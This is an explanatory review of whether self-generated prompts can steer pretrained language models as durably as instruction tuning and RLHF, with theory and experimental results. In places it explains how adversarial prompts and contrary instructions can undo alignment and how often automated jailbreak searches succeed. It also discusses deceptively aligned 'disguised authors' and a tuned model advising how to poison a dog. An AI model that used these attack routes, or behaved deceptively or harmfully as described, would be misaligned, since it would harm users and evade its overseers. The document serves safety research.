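# Steering pretrained language models with self-generated prompts, compared with RLHF and instruction tuning

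## Pretrained models and the ways to change their behaviour

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers pretrain the model by running a neural network over an enormous body of text, most of it web pages, and adjusting the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its predictions are good. The result is called a pretrained model or base model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and on people's judgements of answers, which changes the weights again and produces a tuned model.

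A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights by putting text before the user's question, such as a description of a helpful and harmless assistant followed by a few example answers. This costs less than fine-tuning, and a model can write the text. Researchers disagree about how much of fine-tuning these prompts can replace, especially for safety.

### Predicting the next token

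Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. After the phrase "The study found that", to take an example from Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Pretraining compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and changes the weights θ so as to lower the loss

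$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

To generate text, the program draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and repeats this with the longer text until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

That loss does not measure whether the model answers questions, tells the truth or serves the interests of the person typing. Given "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This is a sensible prediction, since questions on the web often come in lists. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests about climate change or the big bang (Kahn, 2022, *OpenAI says its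 making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*). *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four habits of untuned models: they repeat the question, invent further questions, add background to the question, or answer it in a way people dislike.

Pretrained models often still contain the relevant knowledge. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar.

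A pretrained model may also give a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly. Textbooks include wrong answers to explain the mistakes, and Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, found such passages in a public pretraining corpus. A model that has learned this pattern may answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect. They conclude that nobody can treat a pretrained model's output as an honest attempt at the right answer. The same caution ought to apply to safety, because a harmful completion is better evidence of what text was likely in that context than of what the model would write in another.

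### Changing the text

Prompt steering exploits this dependence on context. The prompt is all the text that the model receives before it starts to write. It may include a system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the user's message, and in-context examples, which are sample questions and answers for the model to imitate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. The weights stayed the same throughout. If x is the question, y the answer and c the steering text, then

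$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid c, x), \qquad p_\theta(y \mid c, x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid c, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

with θ fixed. The developer chooses c and nothing else.

A pretrained model continues a system prompt like any other text, so the prompt has to make a good answer the likely continuation. One such prompt, reproduced in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024), first introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. It then describes the assistant as helpful, respectful and honest, and forbids harmful or illegal content "even if it may be helpful". It ends with the user's question under the label "Query:" and an empty "Answer:", so that the text looks like a transcript with one reply missing.

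Because prompting doesn't change the weights, a single copy of the model can serve many purposes. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) got an untuned Llama 2 to chat by fetching about nine relevant examples for each question. It notes that a server could apply different alignment objectives to different requests in the same batch. However, the model must process the extra text, which takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once.

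Like prompt steering, reward-guided decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it changes the sampling rather than the prompt. A separate scoring model either picks the best of several finished answers or shifts the probabilities token by token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds a harm penalty to the score.

### Changing the weights

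Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the next-token loss but trains on instructions paired with good answers. Special markers, which the model is unlikely to have seen in pretraining, show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Chan and colleagues regard these markers as the real change of objective. Only good answers follow the assistant's marker in the training data, so within that data a likely continuation is the same as a good answer.

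Instruction tuning shows a model what to write but not which of two acceptable answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the classic version, InstructGPT, from GPT-3 at OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they called the next-token objective "misaligned" with the aim of following instructions helpfully and safely, and they corrected for it in three stages.

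1. Supervised training. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the team tuned GPT-3 on a set of some 13,000 prompts.
2. A reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The team trained a second network to give each answer a score r(x, y), using for every pair the loss $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point in score amounts to a 73% chance that a person would prefer that answer.
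3. Reinforcement learning. On 31,000 further prompts the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The last stage needs a brake. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that chases its score without limit will find answers that score well and read badly. So the training maximises

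$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after supervised training, and the KL divergence measures how far the two have drifted apart. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs about 2.3β in reward. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. (The best possible solution to this problem has an exact formula, which matters for any theoretical comparison with prompts.)

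Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a prompt of in-context examples 71% of the time. So in 2022 a prompt closed part of the gap, but tuning still worked clearly better. The comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT, because the prompt came from a small competition in which two authors each spent an hour trying out prefixes, and the test questions came from customers who were already using InstructGPT models.

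Safety was not the main target of InstructGPT's training. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, a gain that came from the prompt and the tuning together. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

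The same announcement says the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. The procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. If this account is right, a good enough prompt might unlock the same abilities. Lambert, who has trained many open models, accepts it for light tuning but thinks it is becoming less accurate for the most advanced models. Developers now follow instruction tuning with preference training (sometimes by direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model) and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 5% as many processor hours as its pretraining, and Lambert expects such shares to grow. Comparisons from 2022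 and 2023 therefore test prompts against much lighter tuning than current assistants receive.

In principle-based tuning, a model follows written principles to write or judge answers, and developers then use its output as training data. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example.

### What "self-generated" can mean

Studies use the phrase, and its cousin "self-alignment", for quite different arrangements.

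A self-generated prompt, in the strict sense, is written by the model it steers. In *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) had a pretrained model generate its own examples and then work from them, without help from any other model. On four text classification tasks, this clearly beat using no examples, and each generated example was worth roughly 0.6 of a real one. However, classification is very different from refusing harmful requests.

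In a looser sense, a "self-generated" prompt can be one that a stronger model writes. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which models align themselves, but in its main experiments GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model from OpenAI, proposed the revisions to the prompt and scored the results. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote 13 of the 16 starting examples at an earlier stage. Such an experiment can show how well a pretrained model follows directions from a tuned one, but it still relies on the tuning of the model that writes the prompt.

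Self-generated prompts can also differ in when the model writes them. A model may write one prompt in advance for every user, or new steering text for each answer, as in *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023), where the model first makes up examples and then uses them to answer. New text can fit the question more closely, but it takes extra computation every time, nobody can check it beforehand, and a malicious question can influence the text meant to guard against it.

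How well a self-generated prompt works depends heavily on which model writes it. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, showed models a few worked examples of a task and asked for an instruction that would fit them. InstructGPT reached 65.7% of human performance and the original GPT-3 only 9.8%, so writing a good prompt was largely a skill of the tuned model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, had three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, write their own safety guidelines. The safety score averages how often a model avoids unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it avoids over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. On a set of disguised requests, the smallest model scored 0.776 with its own guideline and 0.928 with one written by the next size up, so it was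 much better at following good guidelines than at writing them.

### Five tests of durable safety

A model that behaves well on a single question, with its prompt in place, has passed an easy examination. Durable safety asks for good behaviour under five kinds of strain:

- long conversations, in which the steering text or the training recedes behind thousands of words of dialogue;
- contrary instructions, when a user, or a document that the model reads, tells it to drop its rules;
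- unfamiliar requests, unlike anything in the prompt or the training data;
- removal of the prompt;
- later training, including training for some quite unrelated purpose.

Prompting and tuning can both fail in long conversations, under contrary instructions and on unfamiliar requests. A prompt is vulnerable in the first two cases because it shares the context with everything the user types and is only one of many influences on the next token. Barolo notes that models attend less to the middle of a long input than to its ends. *In-Context Alignment* left conversations of several turns as an open question. But a tuned model also generates its output from this shared context, so tuning doesn't guarantee that it will avoid these problems.

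Removing the prompt tests whether a change in behaviour is stored in the weights. Deleting a prompt c returns the distribution to $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, so a change made only by prompting disappears by definition. The test becomes informative after prompt distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this. The middle-sized Qwen3 scored 0.726 untreated, 0.960 with a guideline in its prompt, and 0.867 without the guideline after training on guided answers. It kept about three fifths of the gain but refused too often, and the rate at which it properly handled harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 0.967 to 0.833. On a second set of harmful requests, which had supplied no training data, its rate of safe responses rose from 0.067 to 0.778. An automated search for wordings that would break the trained models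 still succeeded on 28% to 58% of the harmful tasks, even against the best version in each setting.

Later fine-tuning can erode the changes that earlier tuning made to a model's weights. Anyone can paste a prompt back in after such training, though it may not work as before because the weights have changed. In practice, the ability to remove a prompt or retrain a model depends largely on access. Users of a hosted service normally can't delete the system prompt or retrain the model, while someone who has downloaded the weights can do both.

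### Models that were tuned already

Recent work on prompts and safety often uses models that have already been tuned. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave a guideline to Qwen3, which had been through extensive tuning. A prompt given to a tuned model can draw on refusals and politeness the model has already learned in tuning. A developer may learn a great deal from such a study about improving a finished assistant, but it does not show what a pretrained model can do. Singla and colleagues report results for both kinds of model, but their scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo concern a tuned assistant, and only those for an untuned Mistral 7B show what a pretrained model can do.

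*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the output of other language models, and prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. If a model has been trained on thousands of chatbot transcripts, a prompt written as a transcript can draw on them, and some of its effect comes from the tuning of the original chatbot. The GPT-3 of 2020 came before nearly all such text, but it was far weaker than today's models. InstructGPT's better results against it therefore don't show how well a prompt would work on a strong pretrained model that had never been trained on a chatbot's answers.

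## What theory says prompts and training can change

Pretraining text has many authors, and a model that predicts it well has to infer from the first lines of a document what kind of author is writing. A safety leaflet and a prank forum might both open with a question about bleach, and they continue very differently. Theorists often describe prompting in these terms. If a stands for a kind of author, the probability of an answer y to a question x after steering text c is

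$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, x)\; p(y \mid a, c, x),$$

and the steering text works mainly through the first factor, the probability that each kind of author is writing. With just two kinds, safe (S) and unsafe (U), Bayes' rule gives the odds:

$$\frac{p(S \mid c)}{p(U \mid c)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(U)} \times \frac{p(c \mid S)}{p(c \mid U)}.$$

If safe and unsafe authors start out equally likely, a prompt that safe authors are 20 times as likely to write moves the odds to 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of a safe author. If a user then adds contrary text of equal strength, the two factors cancel and the chance returns to 50%. If tuning has already set the odds at 99 to 1 and there is no protective prompt, the same contrary text lowers them to 99 to 20, or 83%. A second contrary passage, equally strong and independent of the first, would lower the chance to 20%.

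On this account, tuning gives the model an initial bias toward the trained behavior that no user can delete, but opposing text weakens that bias at the same rate as it weakens the effect of a prompt. The account doesn't require the network to contain a list of authors. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that any language model's distribution can be written as a mixture, for instance over the sources of its training text. Whether real models update that mixture by Bayes' rule is an empirical question.

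Prompting can't produce every mixture, either. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a predictor pretrained on coins of every possible bias, all equally common. A prompt of heads and tails concentrates the predictor's distribution over biases around a single peak, so no such prompt can make it predict as if the coin must be one of exactly two types, say 20% heads or 80% heads. Soft prompts, which feed the network freely chosen vectors instead of those for real words, improved the predictions but did not overcome this limit. Changing the weights is more flexible because it alters how the network updates on its input. By analogy, it may be hard to prompt a model to answer nearly everything but firmly decline a few things if hardly anyone in the pretraining text behaved that way.

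### The best possible result of RLHF

RLHF maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, p₀. For a single question x, a little algebra turns that objective into

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

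and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Z doesn't depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So the best p is p* itself.

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2, the reward is 0 for harmful answers and 1 for harmless ones, and β is 0.25. The weight of each harmless answer grows by a factor of e⁴, about 54.6, so the harmful share falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 54.6), or about 0.5%. Halving β cuts it to roughly one in 12,000. No finite reward can bring it to zero, because the exponential is always positive. An answer that has zero probability under the starting model also stays at zero however high its reward, because the exponential only multiplies the starting probability.

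Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and p* as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a target. They argue that the KL penalty is essential to the method. Without it, the optimum is a model that puts all its probability on whichever text has the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Reward-guided decoding fits the same interpretation because it samples from the posterior without changing the weights.

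This puts prompts and RLHF on a common scale, since each multiplies the odds of a safe answer by some factor. The pretraining text determines a prompt's factor, so a prompt writer can only search for wording with a large one. A developer using RLHF sets the factor directly through the reward and β.

The formula also applies separately to each x, which includes whatever the user has typed. In the example, if contrary text raises the starting model's harmful share from 20% to 80%, the optimum's harmful share is 7%, and if it raises the starting share to 99%, the optimum's is 64%. So an ideally trained model resists moderate pressure well but strong pressure badly. A real model will match the formula only where training covered similar contexts. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the target, and that their theory doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF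 experiments.

A developer can also define a stricter target distribution, which gives forbidden texts a probability of exactly zero and leaves the relative odds of all other texts unchanged. Ordinary RLHF doesn't aim for this distribution, which affects how far a hostile user can steer a model.

### Can a rare behaviour always be brought back?

Wolf and colleagues set out to prove that it can. They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness, and split the model into two components:

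$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The theorem requires the ill-behaved component P₋ to have a weight α above zero and an average score at or below some negative number γ. P₋ must also remain distinguishable from P₊, meaning that in text drawn from P₋, each new sentence must on average raise the log-odds that P₋ is the source by more than some fixed amount δ, however much text came before.

Given these assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's average score as close to γ as an attacker likes. As in the two-author example, a long enough run of text typical of P₋ outweighs any initial odds against P₋. If α is 1%, the log-odds begin at about −4.6, so an attacker needs around 4.6/δ sentences to reach even odds. If α is one in a million, the figure is 13.8/δ. Training that makes a behaviour 10,000 times rarer therefore only triples the length of text needed to restore it.

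A further theorem shows that an aligning prompt delays an attacker but does not stop one. It assumes a stronger form of distinguishability and a bound on how much the evidence from each sentence can vary. In the simple odds model, if the prompt shifts the odds against the attacker by a factor of 20, the attacker needs another 3/δ sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for attacks spread over several turns of conversation and for systems that generate several answers and keep the best-behaved one.

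It is realistic to assume that α is positive, because networks of this kind give every token some probability, and RLHF with a KL penalty makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them. The split into components is also a safe assumption, since it is only a way of writing the distribution.

The assumption that each new sentence keeps adding evidence is much stronger. After a page of hostile text, the next hostile sentence might be nearly as likely to come from a well-behaved author who is quoting, moderating or studying such material as from an ill-behaved one. The evidence from each sentence would then shrink towards zero, and the odds might never shift to favour the ill-behaved author. A tuned model may also have learned to treat the user's words as something to answer, which makes them weak evidence about who is writing the reply. The theorem doesn't distinguish the user's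 words from the reply, because it treats the whole context as one text. The prompt that it proves exists may also be longer than the context window.

Wolf and colleagues tested some of this on Meta's LLaMA models. They estimated the distinguishability and the variance, and found that the prompted model's distribution moved closer to that of an ill-behaved component as the prompt grew. Prompts built by the method in their proof misaligned the models. They also report preliminary signs that RLHF makes unwanted behaviour more distinguishable, which would raise δ and shorten the text an attacker needs. These results support the mechanism for the models and behaviours they tested, but don't establish that δ stays above a fixed floor in every tuned model. The theorem also doesn't cover separate filters that block a request before it reaches the model.

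The result gives no reason to think that RLHF is safe in principle where prompting is not, since both leave α above zero. But tuning still matters in practice. Wolf and colleagues note that pretrained models need little provocation to behave badly, and an attacker who can enter only a limited amount of text may never overcome the margin that tuning provides.

### Evidence about a text, not facts about its author

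So far we have treated a prompt as evidence for a safe author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines what a prompt is evidence of. It compares a pretrained model to a predictor of camera footage, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. Someone who prompts the model can tell it only that the camera recorded certain words, not that the words are true. Similarly, footage of a diamond in a vault could show a real diamond or a picture that someone put in front of the lens.

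Their illustration uses a tuned version of GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to contain a full solution. The new heading changed what sort of document was likely, but it didn't ensure that the contents were the model's best attempt at a solution. A prompt for the definitive textbook on alignment, complete with endorsements, might just as well produce an April Fools' joke.

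The same problem affects a prompt that describes a helpful and harmless assistant. Suppose the earlier example also includes disguised authors, who write exactly as safe authors would for now but behave badly later. If the starting shares are 50% safe, 45% openly unsafe and 5% disguised, a prompt that safe and disguised authors are each 20 times more likely to write than openly unsafe ones changes the shares to about 87%, 4% and 9%. Enough text of the same kind would leave almost no openly unsafe authors, but the disguised share would stay at about 9% because nothing in the prompt separates disguised authors from safe ones. A model that writes its own prompts can easily produce more such text, but this won't reduce the disguised share.

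Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to have a powerful model predict what an AI would say next, since the AI it predicts may not be safe. They would rather have it predict capable humans. Their advice concerns models more advanced than those of 2023, but it applies to any prompt written as a transcript of a conversation with an AI assistant, which is the most common form.

They suggest two ways to raise the odds of getting a genuine document rather than a fake. A developer can add observations that a fake would be unlikely to match, such as the same document appearing on several different days, detailed technical reviews, and news reports from reliable outlets. Or a developer can label the pretraining text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt can later specify a trustworthy source. They concede that a label is still only an observation, which someone could fake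 or apply wrongly.

If a person can check a single reply and finds it good, its author doesn't seem to matter. Someone with a correct recipe doesn't need to know whether it came from a "sincere" distribution. The author matters more for unfamiliar requests and long conversations, where checking is hard and a disguised author would behave differently from a safe one.

Training has the same limitation as prompting. Hubinger and colleagues treat supervised tuning and RLHF with a KL penalty as other ways of conditioning the pretrained model, though they are unsure whether "predictor" still describes the model after RLHF. A reward that depends only on the answers raises the probability of safe and disguised authors by the same factor, just as the prompt did. It separates them only if training includes situations in which they would answer differently. Developers can look for such situations, which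 gives training an advantage if they find them.

### What a prefix does inside the network

The Bayesian account describes what goes into a model and what comes out. To see what a prompt can do in between, one has to look at attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. At each position i, an attention head computes a set of weights A_ij that sum to one and outputs a weighted average of vectors, $t_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when someone puts a single extra vector s in front of the content. If position i gives that vector a share $a_i$ of its attention, the output becomes

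$$t_i' = a_i v_s + (1 - a_i)\, t_i.$$

A prefix scales down an attention head's original output and adds a vector in a fixed direction. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't change the relative attention among the content tokens. If a head gave three words 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention and the prefix takes half of the total, the words now get 30%, 15% and 5%, so their ranking stays the same.

The result covers prefix-tuning, in which a developer optimises extra vectors at every layer. An ordinary prompt is a weaker special case, because its vectors have to come from real words. So the limit also applies to any prompt a model writes.

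Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on small transformers. They trained one with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it reached 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but using a prefix instead gave 0%. The head had learned to attend to small numbers first, and no prefix could make it attend to large ones first.

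They then trained a model on four tasks at once: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each number and adding two. With nothing in the input to show which task was wanted, the model chose more or less at random. A prefix for a single task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix reached 93% accuracy on a task that had never appeared in training, sorting up and then adding one, but only 1% on counting how often each number occurred. They also tested the counting task in another model, comparing a prefix of 12 vectors with a small weight update that had as many adjustable parameters. The update reached 92% accuracy and the prefix 0%.

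The formula holds for one layer at a time. A prefix that shifts the first layer's output changes the second layer's input, and so can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues show that these later effects are more restricted than those of fine-tuning, because each added term depends on one content token rather than on a pair. They note that they mostly studied toy problems, and that a model trained on much of the internet may have far more skills for a prompt to combine.

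A large pretrained model has probably learned to decline requests politely, give warnings and suggest alternatives, because people do these things in writing. If so, a prompt can make the model safer just by selecting these skills. But telling a dangerous request from a similar harmless one may take finer distinctions than the model has learned. If prompts can only bring out existing skills, then every successful adversarial prompt against a tuned model also brings out something that tuning left in place. Petrov and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods mask unwanted skills without removing them.

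### How prompting can also be universal

A few months later, the same three researchers published a proof that appears to show the opposite. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) constructs a single attention head with fixed weights that can approximate any continuous function on a sphere, to any precision, given the right prefix.

The prefix stores the function as a set of vectors, each holding a location on the sphere and the function's value there. The input attends most strongly to the nearest locations, and the head outputs a weighted average of the stored values, much as one might estimate a village's temperature from nearby weather stations.

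With many prefix vectors, the earlier formula becomes

$$t_i' = \sum_k a_{ik} v_k + \Big(1 - \sum_k a_{ik}\Big)\, t_i,$$

and the first sum can vary with the input, because different inputs attend to different parts of the prefix. The construction drives the last term to zero, so attention among the content tokens no longer matters. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, gives the same explanation. A prompt can't change how the user's words attend to one another, but it can determine what they find when they attend to the prompt. Trained prefixes seem to make little use of this freedom. In the 2023 experiments, attention over the prefix stayed almost constant whatever the input was.

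The construction also uses a very long prefix. For a function on a sphere of dimension m, the prefix length that the proof guarantees is enough grows as $\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$, where ε is the permitted error. With m = 8, the smallest case the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies that length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. When a network's weights are trained instead, the number of parameters needed typically grows as $\varepsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error multiplies it by 256. Petrov and colleagues warn that their bound may be far from the best possible. But Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, prove a lower bound for a transformer with one layer and one head: the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorise an arbitrary dataset grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

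Other universality results are similar. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a finite transformer exists that can compute any computable function given a suitable prompt, much as a computer runs a program. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even without pretraining, one attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that meets a standard smoothness condition, given the right soft prompt, though this requires a long prompt with large vectors.

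The random network in that last result has learned nothing about language or harm, so everything it does must come from the prompt. In a chatbot, by contrast, a safety prompt of a few hundred words works because the pretrained model has already learned what "harmless" means. The universality theorems don't establish how much a short text can get from such a model. According to Petrov, it is still unknown whether training ever produces a universal model and whether today's pretrained models are universal.

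### Prompts and activations in 2026

Recent experiments measure how prompts change a full language model's activations, which are the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model answer with a steering prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference, which is the prompt's effect at each token, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others.

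This matters because activation steering, an alternative to prompting that also leaves the weights unchanged, usually adds the same vector at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a replacement that keeps a single direction per layer but uses each token's activations to calculate how far to push. They compared the methods on three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination), keeping the answers about as coherent as those the prompt produced. The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly the answers showed each trait.

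| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Constant vector, one layer, computed from average differences | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Token-specific steering, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Much of the gap came from the number of layers steered and the training method, since constant vectors trained to imitate the prompt at every layer also did well, scoring 95.8, 91.3 and 83.6. Within a single layer, varying the steering vector from token to token clearly helped.

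The 2023 formula for a single prefix vector predicts roughly this kind of push, along one direction and stronger where a token attends more to the prompt. On instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, replacing the prompt with this push often failed to reproduce the prompt's effect, and prompting alone did better on three of four models. Heyman and Vandeputte also cite an argument by Bigelow and colleagues that prompts and constant steering vectors are two ways of changing a model's belief in a hidden concept, which would connect the activations to the Bayesian account. The trait and format experiments used models that were already instruction-tuned, and none of the traits was a safety behaviour such as refusal.

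Training can also change how strongly a prompt affects a model. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B gave more of its attention to the context, in all four subject areas tested, after fine-tuning on questions with eight relevant documents in the context. The share of attention $a_i$ that a prompt receives therefore depends on the weights, so fine-tuning a model may strengthen or weaken the effect of every later prompt.

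## Hand-written prompts compared with tuned models

The universality theorems don't establish how much a prompt of a few hundred words can get from a real pretrained model. One reason for optimism comes from a tuning experiment, *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a pretrained model on just 1,000 examples of good answers. People often liked its replies at least as much as those of heavily tuned commercial products. The researchers explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If tuning only picks out one of the many styles in the pretraining text, a prompt that demonstrates the right style might work as well.

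### A thousand examples

LIMA is LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model from Meta, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection. The questions covered many subjects, and the answers kept to the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF, 65% of the time.

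LIMA did less well on safety. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It failed more often when the user only implied the harm. When a user described a neighbour's barking dog and a plan to slip something into its food, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to use it. The sample is tiny, but the dog example shows a difficulty for the hypothesis, because the model had to infer the purpose of the request before any refusal format could help.

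### Ranking a tuned model's tokens

A good result from little training doesn't show what the training changed. Lin and colleagues looked at this directly by comparing tuned models with their pretrained originals, one token at a time:

1. The tuned model answers a question, always choosing its most probable token.
2. At each position, the pretrained model receives the question and the tuned model's answer so far.
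3. The pretrained model ranks every possible next token, and the researchers record the rank of the one that the tuned model chose.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its RLHF version, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 1,000 questions. The tuned model's token was the pretrained model's most likely token 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. They call the remaining 7.8% of positions "shifted". Two models with instruction tuning but no RLHF gave similar results, and shifted positions made up between 5% and 8% of the total in every pair of pretrained and tuned models.

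Facts mostly came from the pretrained model. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and most of the details of weight and length were also the pretrained model's top-ranked tokens. The tokens that tuning shifted were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here", "However" and "Remember". They also included words that begin refusals, such as "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "apologize".

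The percentages overstate how similar the two models would be in use, because the pretrained model was always given the tuned model's text to continue. After "I'm sorry, but I", almost any model will predict "cannot". Working alone, the pretrained model would have chosen a different token roughly once in every four or five positions, and after the first difference it would have been continuing a different answer.

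Counting tokens equally also hides how much some of them matter, because shifting a small share of tokens can change safety a lot. Suppose a pretrained model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 20% of the time. The rest of the reply is safe 98% of the time if the model opens by refusing, and 5% of the time if it opens by agreeing. Overall, it gives a safe answer 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 24% of the time. If tuning raises the share of refusing openings to 99% and changes nothing else, the share of safe answers rises to 97%, although the tuned and pretrained models still agree on every later token given the same opening.

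It also suggests that a prompt could make a model much safer if it could change the opening.

### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt and called it URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It has a system prompt and three in-context examples, totaling 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. They adapted the system prompt, which is the one described earlier with a rule against harmful content, from Llama-2-Chat's.

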